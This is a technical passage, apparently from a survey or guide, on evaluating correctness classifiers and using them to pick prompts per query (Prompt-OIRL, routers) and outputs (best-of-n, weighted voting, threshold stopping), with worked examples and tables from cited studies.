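| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

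Qwen predicted both models' answers better than Llama did, whereas each model should have predicted its own answers best if it had private information about them. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead on full responses to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. They also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction among five smaller models tested without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B predicted all five models' answers best, with an AUROC of 0.822 for Gemma3-4B's answers, compared with 0.587 for Gemma3-4B itself.

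These results also show why accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. Llama predicted from the query alone whether its answer would be correct, and its 77.6% accuracy was no better than always predicting a right answer. Its AUROC of 0.747 shows that the scores did contain information about correctness.

The researchers then trained a single Qwen3-8B classifier on the records of all eight models, with the name of the answering model in the input. Its AUROC on Llama3.1-8B's answers was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a Qwen3-8B classifier trained on Llama3.1-8B's records alone. AUROC improved for all eight models, by 0.041 on average. Calibration error was low for both classifiers, at 0.023 and 0.017 on Llama3.1-8B.

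Part of this gain came from more training, because the combined classifier was trained on eight times as many records. When the researchers trained both kinds of classifier until they stopped improving, the single-model classifier reached 0.894 and the combined one 0.912. That cut the gap from 0.033 to 0.018.

They also varied how much of each record the classifier could read. The table gives the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B's answers.

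| Input | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's records | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Query and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Query and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A classifier given just the query can learn only which questions models tend to get right. Adding the answer letter lets it use its own knowledge of the subject, and the full response adds clues from the wording, such as "I believe the answer is". Removing the answering model's name had little effect on ranking, lowering the AUROC of the combined classifier given the answer letter only from 0.852 to 0.847.

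The combined classifier worked on models absent from its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a classifier trained on Phi-3-mini's own records. For Qwen3-32B, the two classifiers had equal AUROCs.

More problems appeared when the researchers tested the MMLU classifier on a new dataset, TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions without answer choices. The classifier's ranking was as good as that of one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC of 0.896 versus 0.895), but its calibration was worse (error of 0.105 versus 0.023). Recalibrating on 5% of the new dataset, or roughly 700 records, reduced the error to 0.031 and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching the TriviaQA classifier. An owner whose users start asking new kinds of questions may therefore need only a few hundred new labels. But both datasets mainly test factual knowledge, and a bigger change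 in the questions could worsen the ranking too.

The researchers also tested the effect of batch size, the number of records in each training step. Reducing it from 16 to 1 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.0%, but also raised calibration error from 0.025 to 0.146. In another experiment, they skipped training and instead gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past records along with each new answer and asked for a probability. Its AUROC for Llama3.1-8B was 0.862, slightly above the single-model classifier's, but its calibration error was 0.103 and each answer took about 2.6 seconds.

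The study's AUROC is of limited use for judging best-of-n because each model answered each question only once, so the AUROC compares answers to different questions. The query-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.781 even though it cannot pick the best of several answers from one model to the same question.

### A perfect score that doesn't help

An invented example shows how misleading the usual measures can be. An easy query and a hard query each have ten outputs, of which nine are right for the easy query and one is right for the hard query. A "difficulty classifier" gives 0.9 to every output for the easy query and 0.1 to every output for the hard one.

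The classifier is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are right and 10% of those that score 0.1 are right. The ten right and ten wrong outputs make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the right output comes from the easy query and the wrong one from the hard query, so the right one scores higher. In 18 pairs, both outputs come from the same query and tie. In the last pair, the right output comes from the hard query and scores lower. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

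These scores don't improve best-of-n selection. All ten outputs to each query get the same score, so the system has to pick one at random. It picks a correct output 90% of the time on the easy query and 10% of the time on the hard one, for an average of 50%, the same as without a classifier.

Now consider a "ranking classifier" that gets the difficulty backwards but always puts right outputs above wrong ones for the same query.

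| | Difficulty classifier | Ranking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 9 right outputs to the easy query | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score of the 1 wrong output to the easy query | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score of the 1 right output to the hard query | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score of the 9 wrong outputs to the hard query | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.69 |
| AUROC over all 20 outputs | 0.90 | 0.19 |
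| AUROC within each query | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of the chosen output | 50% | 100% |

The ranking classifier scores very poorly on all three standard measures but makes the right choice every time. It would still be a poor guide to when the system should decline to answer, and the difficulty classifier would be useful for that decision.

Real scores show a milder version of the same problem. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had nine language models answer each question several times and rate their confidence in each response. They then took a majority vote weighted by confidence. The table compares four ways of getting the confidence score, with results averaged over the models and four datasets. The last column shows how much smaller a ten-response weighted vote was than an ordinary vote with the same accuracy.

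| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Right response scored above wrong one, same question | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| The model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response's own words | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of writing 1 rather than 0 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful, while comparing the four methods by how well they ranked answers to the same question put them in the correct order. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar gap in five newer models. They tested four measures of certainty based on a model's next-word probabilities. Every measure was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B,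 the measures were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Neither study tested trained classifiers, but a classifier trained on a log with partial feedback could easily have the same fault.

### Ranking within each query

The most important test is therefore the AUROC within each query. The analyst calculates it separately for every query that has both right and wrong outputs, then averages the results. Queries whose outputs are all right or all wrong are excluded, because choosing a different output would not change whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues weight each remaining query equally, while Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each pair of one right and one wrong output equally, which gives more weight to queries with an even mix.

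A log with partial feedback lacks the data for this test, so the owner has to generate several outputs for each of a few hundred test queries and label them all. If the classifier will choose among instructions, the owner should run every instruction on the same queries, preferably several times each, and check whether instructions with higher scores succeed more often.

The result translates directly into the benefit of choosing between two outputs. Suppose each output to a query is right with probability p, independently, and the AUROC within the query is A. The system succeeds if both outputs are right, or if exactly one is right and it has the higher score:

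P(chosen output is right) = p² + 2p(1 − p) · A

With p = 0.5, an AUROC of 0.5 leaves accuracy at 50%, and a perfect AUROC raises it to 75%. The best AUROC in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, about 0.62, would raise accuracy to 56%.

### Accuracy of the chosen output as n grows

With more than two candidates, the AUROC isn't enough, because best-of-n uses only the output with the highest score. A classifier could rank most outputs well and still score one persuasive mistake above the rest. The owner should measure the accuracy of the chosen output directly for several values of n, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

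Plotting accuracy against n doesn't require new outputs for each value of n. Taubenfeld and colleagues generated 30 responses per question, drew 500 random sets of each size from them and averaged the results. The same procedure works for best-of-n. Three comparisons help interpret the curve: the accuracy of a random output, the accuracy of the most common answer, and the share of sets that contain at least one right output, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach. If a random output is right 50% of the time, the chosen output is right 62% of the time and the limit is 80%, the classifier has gained 12 of the 30 available percentage points. The curve should extend to the largest n the system will use, since accuracy can fall when n gets too large.

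Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing how well a reward model selects outputs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which scores on RewardBench and similar tests had little or no correlation with best-of-n accuracy. In their own experiment with reward models that score each step of a solution, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 77.1 on a test of finding mistakes and Skywork-PRM-7B scored 47.2. Yet when the reward models chose from eight solutions by a Mistral-based model, Skywork's choices were right 49.6% of the time and the Qwen reward model's 48.0%. With solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Skywork's choices were right 80.0% of the time and the Qwen reward model's 82.8%. The owner should therefore test selection on outputs from the model that the system will use.

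### New queries, instructions and models

An average over mixed test data can hide a failure on new material, so it is better to report results separately for each kind of new material. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, which predicts whether attempts to steer a language model's output will work, tests its predictor on new combinations of familiar prompts and concepts, and on concepts missing from the training data.

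The owner can test a classifier that chooses instructions on new queries with familiar instructions, and then on new queries with new instructions. The first result is enough if the system will only choose from a fixed list, but the second matters more if it will also consider instructions that engineers write later. To check how the classifier handles new models, the owner can leave one model's records out of training, test on them, and repeat this for each model in the log.

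Even a small change can cause errors. Liu and colleagues report that replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. A change of subject matter can cause errors too. In another experiment they cite, a reward model for mathematics improved the accuracy of voting among answers by 4.8 percentage points on mathematics questions but by only 0.2 points on history questions.

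All of these results need a margin of error, and several outputs for one query aren't independent evidence. A thousand outputs for 50 queries give little evidence of how the classifier will handle the next query. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* therefore resamples whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. The analyst repeats the calculation on many such samples and takes the range that covers 95% of the results. For a decision about deployment, the most useful range is for the difference in accuracy between the classifier's choices and the simplest alternative, such as always using the instruction that did best overall. If that range includes zero, the test hasn't shown that the classifier helps.

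## Choosing an instruction before the model answers

Someone who needs an instruction for a language model usually tests a few on a benchmark and keeps the one with the most right answers. A correctness classifier allows a more ambitious goal, which is to choose separately for every query. If s(x, a) is the probability that instruction a leads to a right answer to query x, the two goals are:

- Best fixed instruction: the a with the highest average s(x, a) over all queries.
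- Best instruction for each query: for every x, the a with the highest s(x, a).

Choosing the best instruction for each query does at least as well on average as using the best fixed instruction for every query, because the fixed instruction is always one of the options. A real classifier makes mistakes, so it can do worse than the fixed instruction.

Sun and colleagues use GPT-3.5's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show that the same instruction can help on one problem and hurt on another. In one problem, John runs 60 miles a week over three days, for 3 hours on the first day and half as long on each of the other two. When told to think step by step, GPT-3.5 correctly divided 60 miles by 6 hours and got 10 miles per hour. With no instruction, it divided one day's 20 miles by the week's 6 hours and got 3.33. In another problem, Mary has 80 potted plants, receives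 18 more and gives away 40. With no instruction, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 58. When told to think step by step, it left out the 18 new plants and answered 40.

### How Prompt-OIRL works

Sun and colleagues built Prompt-OIRL, a method for finding the best instruction for each query. OIRL stands for "offline inverse reinforcement learning".

The method starts with records left over from benchmarking. Sun and colleagues used six published instructions. The simplest were "The answer is:" and "Let's think step by step:". A third asked the model to work step by step to be sure of the right answer, a fourth asked it to split the question into smaller ones, and the last two asked it to imagine three experts solving the problem together. GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and TigerBot-13B-Chat answered questions from GSM8K and two easier arithmetic datasets, MAWPS and SVAMP, with each instruction. GSM8K has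 7,473 training questions, so the six instructions produce 44,838 records per model.

Next, Sun and colleagues turned each query and each instruction into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They trained boosted trees with cross-entropy to predict the correctness label from these embeddings, using a separate classifier for each language model and dataset. They also tried neural networks, but these tended to predict the same label for every record.

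For each new query, the system uses best-of-n to choose an instruction before the language model runs. The candidates can include instructions that never appeared in the records. Sun and colleagues prepared 110 such instructions. GPT-4 wrote 100 of them, including "Let's tackle this as a mechanic examines an engine, part by part".

### Gains and costs

The table shows the share of right answers on new queries, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

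| Instructions in the records | Best fixed instruction | Classifier chooses among the same instructions | Classifier can also choose new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 64.6% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 24.3% (11.5 percentage points) with one instruction in the records and 8.8% (5.2 points) with five. With five or six instructions, most of the gain comes from choosing among familiar instructions, and the new ones add about one point.

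The comparison behind the 24.3% figure favors the classifier, which can choose the new instructions as well, while the baseline operator knows only one instruction, which may be a poor one. An operator who tested all six instructions and always used the best would get 59.4%, slightly more than the classifier's 59.0%.

It is also unclear how the classifier could have chosen well in that setting. Decision trees can split only on inputs that vary in the training data. If the records cover one instruction, its embedding is the same in every row, so the trees should give all candidate instructions the same score. The gain must depend on some detail the paper doesn't describe.

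Sun and colleagues compare the cost of Prompt-OIRL with that of self-criticism, in which the language model answers the query with every instruction and then judges each of its own answers. With 110 candidate instructions, self-criticism takes 220 calls and costs about $0.10 per query with GPT-3.5. Prompt-OIRL costs about $0.0006, because embeddings are cheap and GPT-3.5 answers only once. With six candidates, self-criticism costs $0.0056 and Prompt-OIRL costs $0.0004.

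But few operators would run 110 instructions on every query. The realistic alternative is to use one good instruction every time, which costs about as much as Prompt-OIRL. If nobody has saved the records, generating them adds to the cost. At the paper's estimate of $0.0006 per answer, running six instructions on the GSM8K training questions would cost about $27. Sun and colleagues note that few researchers publish such outputs, and they ask others to release them, including those from instructions that failed.

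### What the classifier could predict

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table compares the success rate of the best of the six instructions with the accuracy of classifiers trained on five instructions. The classifiers were tested on new queries, first with the instructions used in training and then with new ones.

| Dataset | Language model | Success rate of the best instruction | Classifier accuracy, familiar instructions | Classifier accuracy, new instructions |
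|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | GPT-3.5 | 85.5% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| MAWPS | LLaMA-2 | 64.6% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| MAWPS | TigerBot | 53.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% |
| SVAMP | GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| SVAMP | LLaMA-2 | 63.7% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| SVAMP | TigerBot | 64.5% | 73.8% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-2 | 24.8% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| GSM8K | TigerBot | 39.4% | 64.6% | 64.3% |

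On GSM8K, the hardest dataset, the classifier learned little. For GPT-3.5 with familiar instructions, its accuracy was 65.6% and its precision, the share of predicted successes that were correct, was 65.7%. Predicting success every time would make both figures equal the overall success rate, which here must be close to 66%, so the classifier was probably predicting success almost every time. Self-criticism had nearly the same figures (66.2% and 65.6%), so GPT-3.5 probably approved almost all of its own answers too.

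LLaMA-2 failed at least 75% of the time with every instruction, so a program that always predicted failure would have been more accurate than both the classifier (72.6%) and self-criticism (20.5%). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails for weaker models on the hardest problems, and suggest rebalancing the training data.

The classifier may have been useful for selection on GSM8K despite these figures, because it could predict success for all six instructions and still score the best one highest. The paper doesn't report the AUROC within each query, which would show whether the classifier was useful for selection.

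Accuracy fell with new instructions in all nine rows, including a 45-point drop for TigerBot on MAWPS. This is a serious weakness because part of the method's appeal is that it can evaluate untried instructions.

The results on the easier datasets, by contrast, look too good. The classifier correctly predicted 96% of GPT-3.5's outcomes before GPT-3.5 had written anything, whereas in the much later study by Xiao and colleagues, a classifier that saw only the query did no better than the base rate. The gains from selection are also strikingly large. The paper's appendix lists almost the same GPT-3.5 figures under both MAWPS and SVAMP, and their baseline fits SVAMP. In these figures, the best fixed instruction was right 71.8% of the time, and a perfect choice among the six would have been right 88.2% of the time. The classifier's choices were right 85.5% of the time, about five sixths of the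 possible gain.

Close copies of the same question in the training and test data would explain this. The published SVAMP dataset has 1,000 problems, but Sun and colleagues count 19,690 examples. A much simpler method also did as well as the boosted trees. It found the most similar training query, reused an instruction that had worked on it, and was right 85.3% of the time. A classifier trained on GSM8K records, which would contain no such copies, improved on the best fixed instruction by only about two points on the same test. This doesn't prove that copies caused the gains, since easy problems may be more predictable, but a log's owner shouldn't expect similar gains once duplicates are removed.

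### Is it inverse reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. For example, it might be used to estimate from an expert's driving how much the driver values speed, comfort and safety, so that a program can pursue the same goals.

Sun and colleagues explain the method's name by treating the instruction as an action and the correctness of the answer as its reward. A deployed system can't compute that reward, so it needs a learned substitute. It then searches for the instruction that the substitute scores highest, much as RLHF trains a language model against a learned reward. They call the method "offline" because neither learning the substitute nor searching for an instruction requires calling the language model. This is possible because choosing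 an instruction is a single decision, so the method doesn't have to predict how one action changes the situation for the next.

The name Prompt-OIRL is misleading, although the analogy with RLHF is reasonable. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from an expert's choices, whereas every row of Prompt-OIRL's data already records the reward as a 1 or a 0, and the failures are as informative as the successes. Learning to predict a recorded label is ordinary supervised classification, and Sun and colleagues describe the training as a classification task.

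The closest established name for this problem is a contextual bandit, in which a system sees some information, picks one option and immediately receives a reward. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes bandits from fuller forms of reinforcement learning by this reliance on immediate feedback, and lists prompt selection among their uses. An owner who treats the log as bandit data will keep the failures, which might be discarded if the log were seen as expert demonstrations, and will ask how the old system chose its options. Kiyohara and colleagues start from that question in their work on learning to choose instructions from users' clicks.

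### How much the best instruction still varies

Prompt-OIRL used language models from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. Choosing an instruction for each query is useful only if different instructions still succeed on different questions.

For small models, the instruction can change which questions the model answers correctly. *RCCM* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with Chain of Draft, which asks for very short intermediate steps. On 120 mathematics questions, Chain of Draft raised the number of right answers from 83 to 98 for Phi-4 Mini Reasoning and lowered it from 88 to 56 for Qwen 2.5 7B. With another instruction, Qwen also got 88 right, but it corrected ten of its step-by-step mistakes and made ten new ones. On 500 harder questions, always picking the best of six instructions for each question would have beaten the best single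 instruction by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some of these effects reflect limits on output length more than reasoning. On 60 of the questions, asking Phi to be concise raised its right answers from 28 to 40 when the system cut off outputs at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole net gain came from answers that had previously hit the limit and now finished within it. On another 60 questions, the average gain was 18.3 points with that limit but only 6.7 with a limit twice as long. A log should therefore record the length limit and whether the output reached it. Otherwise, a classifier may learn to favour brevity and continue to do so long after someone has raised the limit.

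The gap between a perfect choice and the best fixed instruction also exaggerates what a classifier could gain, because it includes luck. If every instruction gives a right answer to a query 70% of the time, choosing between them can't help, but at least one of six independent runs will still be right 99.9% of the time. Zhang and Zhang reduced this problem by turning off random sampling, but a trivial change in wording can still determine whether a borderline answer is right, for reasons that a classifier can't learn.

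Running each instruction many times on the same question separates real differences from chance. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 100 times per wording. GPT-4o's accuracy with "Please answer the following question" was 61 percentage points higher than with "I order you to answer the following question" on one question, and 63 points lower on another. Differences that large are very unlikely to be chance, even though they are the extremes from 198 questions. But the two wordings did about equally well over all the questions, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which would help on a given question. A classifier could use such differences only if they followed a pattern that carried over to new questions.

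*When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar wordings of a request to rank genes from experimental data produced different rankings, even when each wording gave stable results on repeated runs. Average accuracy can also differ greatly between prompts. In *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), accuracy on thermodynamics questions ranged from 36% to 54% across 17 ways of prompting, with a run-to-run error of about three points.

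Models that reason at length before answering seem to depend much less on prompt wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another described an expert and a detailed method, and a third asked for a single letter only. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts. The reasoning phase could be disabled in only two of the models, and disabling it reduced accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

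GPT-5 already scored 98.8%, so even a perfect choice of wording could add only 1.2 points. The result is less conclusive for the weaker models in the study, which scored around 60%, because a change of wording could help on some questions and hurt on others without changing the average, as happened with GPT-4o. Insensitivity to wording on multiple-choice questions also doesn't extend to every task. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that newer models still respond to small changes in phrasing, requested format and available tools, although their examples don't need to be written as carefully.

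### Choosing a way of working

For current models, the more promising options change what the model does, such as whether it searches the web, runs code or reasons before answering. *HRBench* (2026), for instance, benchmarks strategies for switching a model's thinking mode on or off.

The closest modern counterpart to Prompt-OIRL is the router in *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It chooses among six methods: answering directly, reasoning step by step, alternating reasoning with tool use (ReAct), planning before acting, revising a draft, and solving the problem with code. Zhou, Tan and colleagues tested all six with four models, including GPT-5, on 761 tasks from ten benchmarks.

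No option was best for every model and benchmark. ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72% on GAIA, which requires looking things up. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark from 85% to 70% but raised the score of the much weaker Qwen3-30B from 18% to 64%. Some of the swings probably reflect badly formatted answers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82% to 12% on a mathematics benchmark when it used ReAct, and access to tools shouldn't make a model that much worse at mathematics.

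The router uses logistic regression, a simpler classifier than boosted trees, to predict the cheapest option that will solve a task from an embedding of the task and 22 other features. On held-out tasks, its average accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best fixed option and 47.6% for always answering directly. It closed about a quarter of the gap between always answering directly and choosing perfectly for each task, far less than the five sixths that Prompt-OIRL closed on SVAMP. With GPT-5, it used half as many tokens as ReAct.

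Even this modest gain may not carry over to a real log. One of the 22 features is the benchmark's name, which users' questions don't have. For GPT-5, the best router without embeddings only tied with the best fixed option at 62.4%. Adding embeddings raised accuracy to 64.2%, or about four more right answers on roughly 230 test tasks.

GPT-5 did better still when it read each task and chose the instruction itself, with no training data. It scored 67.1%, although the paper's text says it trailed the router. Its lead over the router was about seven tasks, so it isn't conclusive either. Weaker models chose badly. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B scored well below their results for answering directly because they used tools far too often. A learned router may therefore be most useful for cheap models that can't judge what a task needs. An owner with a strong model should test the model's own choice as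 a baseline.

Other researchers have moved from choosing an instruction to writing one for each query. *QPO* (2024) uses offline reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write instructions suited to each query, and *TRPrompt* (2025) trains one on written feedback about how well its instructions worked. These methods are not limited to a fixed list, but nearly every instruction they write is new, and Prompt-OIRL's classifier performed worst on new instructions.

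Anyone trying the method should start with a few instructions that differ substantially. If one of them is at least as good as the others on almost every query, choosing with a classifier will be little better than always using that one.

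## Choosing among finished outputs with best-of-n

A classifier that chooses an instruction has to predict whether the answer will be correct before the model generates it. If there is enough compute to generate several answers first, the classifier can check each one for mistakes.

### The algorithm and its cost

For a query x, best-of-n samples outputs y₁, ..., yₙ independently from the language model, with enough randomness for them to differ. It returns the output with the highest score r(x, yₖ), breaking ties at random. If each output costs 2 cents to generate and 0.1 cents to score, best-of-16 costs 33.6 cents per query.

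As n increases, waiting time grows more slowly than computation because a server can generate many outputs at once. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons it still grows: the system can't choose until the longest output is finished, some outputs have to wait for others when the server is full, and running more outputs together can slow down every step.

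### What a perfect scorer could achieve

Suppose each output is right with probability p. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and because the outputs are independent, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect scorer finds a right output whenever there is one, so it succeeds with probability

P(at least one right output) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one output is right | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
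|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

Real scorers sometimes prefer a wrong output, so these figures are upper limits.

The formula applies to one query at a time, and applying it to the average p of many queries gives too high a result. Suppose the model always answers half the queries correctly and never the other half. Its average accuracy is 50% however many outputs the system generates. If the model instead had a 50% chance of answering each query correctly, four outputs would include a correct one 94% of the time.

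Training can make a model's outputs too similar for best-of-n to help. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for up to 100 passes over the same mathematics problems. Its accuracy with a single answer kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. The model had become overconfident and produced a narrower range of solutions.

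### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate measures how often the chosen output scores higher than an ordinary output from the same model. If we draw n + 1 outputs, set one aside as the ordinary output and apply best-of-n to the rest, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chosen output wins unless the one set aside scores highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper limit. Ties can bring the win rate below it.

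A high win rate is not evidence of correctness, because the same reward model selects the output and scores the comparison. Best-of-16 would win about 94% of comparisons even if the reward model gave each text an arbitrary score.

A standard formula gives the KL divergence between the chosen outputs and the model's ordinary ones. To derive it, replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the model's ordinary outputs that score lower. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1. The best of n outputs is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, taken over the chosen outputs:

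KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the chosen output. The logarithms are natural.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that the model never produces the same output twice. Their counterexample is a model that produces one of two outputs with equal probability, like a coin. At most, best-of-n can make it always produce the better one, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The table compares the general limits with the values for the coin.

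| n | Highest possible win rate | KL bound | Win rate for the coin | KL for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 71.9% | 0.46 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 75.0% | 0.69 |

The gap depends on n multiplied by the probability that the model would write the chosen output in a single try. If the product is far below 1, duplicates are unlikely and the formula is nearly exact. This is usually the case for long answers, because any exact wording is very improbable. If the product is far above 1, the formula is much too high, and the error grows without limit as n increases. For the question "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap with Gemma 9B at an n of only about 20.

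A perfect right-or-wrong scorer also keeps the divergence low, because it doesn't distinguish between right outputs. If a fraction p of outputs are right, the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/p), however large n is. That limit is 1.2 when 30% are right. Researchers use KL divergence to compare best-of-n with RLHF because they think a smaller shift preserves more of the original model's abilities. Comparisons that use the formula can therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, but not better.

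### Letting the outputs vote

Best-of-n ignores how many outputs agree with each other. Majority voting does the opposite: it ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer. Score-weighted voting uses both by adding up the scores of all the outputs that reach the same answer. In the notation of Agrawal and colleagues, the total for an answer a is

V(a) = Σ v(sᵢ), summed over the solutions sᵢ that end in a

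where v(sᵢ) is the score of a solution, and the system returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model answers the coat question six times.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| $50 | 0.70, 0.65 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| $32 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Majority voting returns $48 and best-of-n returns $32. The weighted vote returns the right answer, $50, because one inflated score isn't enough to decide the vote. Voting requires final answers that software can compare and match, so it suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions better than essays or computer programs, which are rarely identical.

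*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using 128 outputs per question from the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the paper's results with GRM, an existing reward model.

| Method | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 64.0% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| Majority vote | 66.4% | 52.5% | 80.4% | 76.2% |
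| Score-weighted vote | 67.5% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 77.4% |

The weighted vote did slightly better than the two simpler methods on the first three benchmarks and very badly on CommonsenseQA. Negative scores may explain the bad result, because each additional vote with a negative score lowers an answer's total. In the coat example, subtracting 1 from every score leaves the best-of-n choice unchanged, but the totals become −2.25 for $48, −0.65 for $50 and −0.20 for $32, so the weighted vote returns $32. Probabilities from a correctness classifier don't have this problem because they are never negative, but raw scores from a preference model can, because their zero point is arbitrary.

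*Majority of the Bests* draws many small random groups from the 128 outputs, picks the highest-scoring output in each group, and returns the most common answer among those picks, without adding scores. A wrong output with a very high score wins only in the groups that include it. The method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model that Rakhsha and colleagues tested, and it needs no extra calls to the language model.

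Voting can also reject a right answer that the model rarely produces. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can remain worse than the best possible choice even with exact scores and unlimited outputs. For example, suppose 5% of outputs reach the ideal answer, worth 1, and 40% reach a flawed answer that deserves partial credit of 0.5. In every 100 outputs, the flawed answer gets about 20 points and the ideal answer about 5, so generating more outputs doesn't help. This can't happen if the scores are exact and wrong answers always get 0.

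### Stopping at the first good output

Best-of-n generates all n outputs even if the first is excellent. A system can instead generate one at a time and return the first whose score reaches a threshold. If an ordinary output reaches it with probability w, Beirami and colleagues show that

average number of outputs = 1/w

win rate = 1 − w/2

KL divergence = log(1/w)

With w = 1/4, the system generates four outputs on average. Its win rate is 87.5%, compared with at most 80% for best-of-4, but its KL divergence is also higher, at 1.39 instead of 0.64. Lowering the threshold until the divergence falls to 0.64 reduces the win rate to 73.5%. A threshold therefore achieves a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same average computation, but a lower one for the same KL divergence.

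The threshold should depend on the cost of trying again. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply a classic rule from economics: stop once the expected improvement from another output no longer covers its cost. The threshold τ is the score at which the two are equal:

average of max(v − τ, 0) = c

Here v is the score of a new output and c is the penalty for generating it, in the same units. If scores are percentiles, the left side is (1 − τ)²/2. With a penalty of 0.005, the threshold τ is 0.9, so the system generates ten outputs on average.

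Preference models give much higher scores to outputs for some prompts than for others, so a fixed stopping threshold would be too easy to reach on some prompts and impossible on others. Kalayci and colleagues estimate a separate threshold for each prompt from the scores seen so far. On two sets of chat prompts, their method matched the average reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer outputs. A well-calibrated correctness classifier can use a fixed threshold, because a score of 0.9 means about a 90% chance of being correct whatever the prompt. Sampling still needs a maximum number of attempts, since on a hard prompt no output might reach 0.9.

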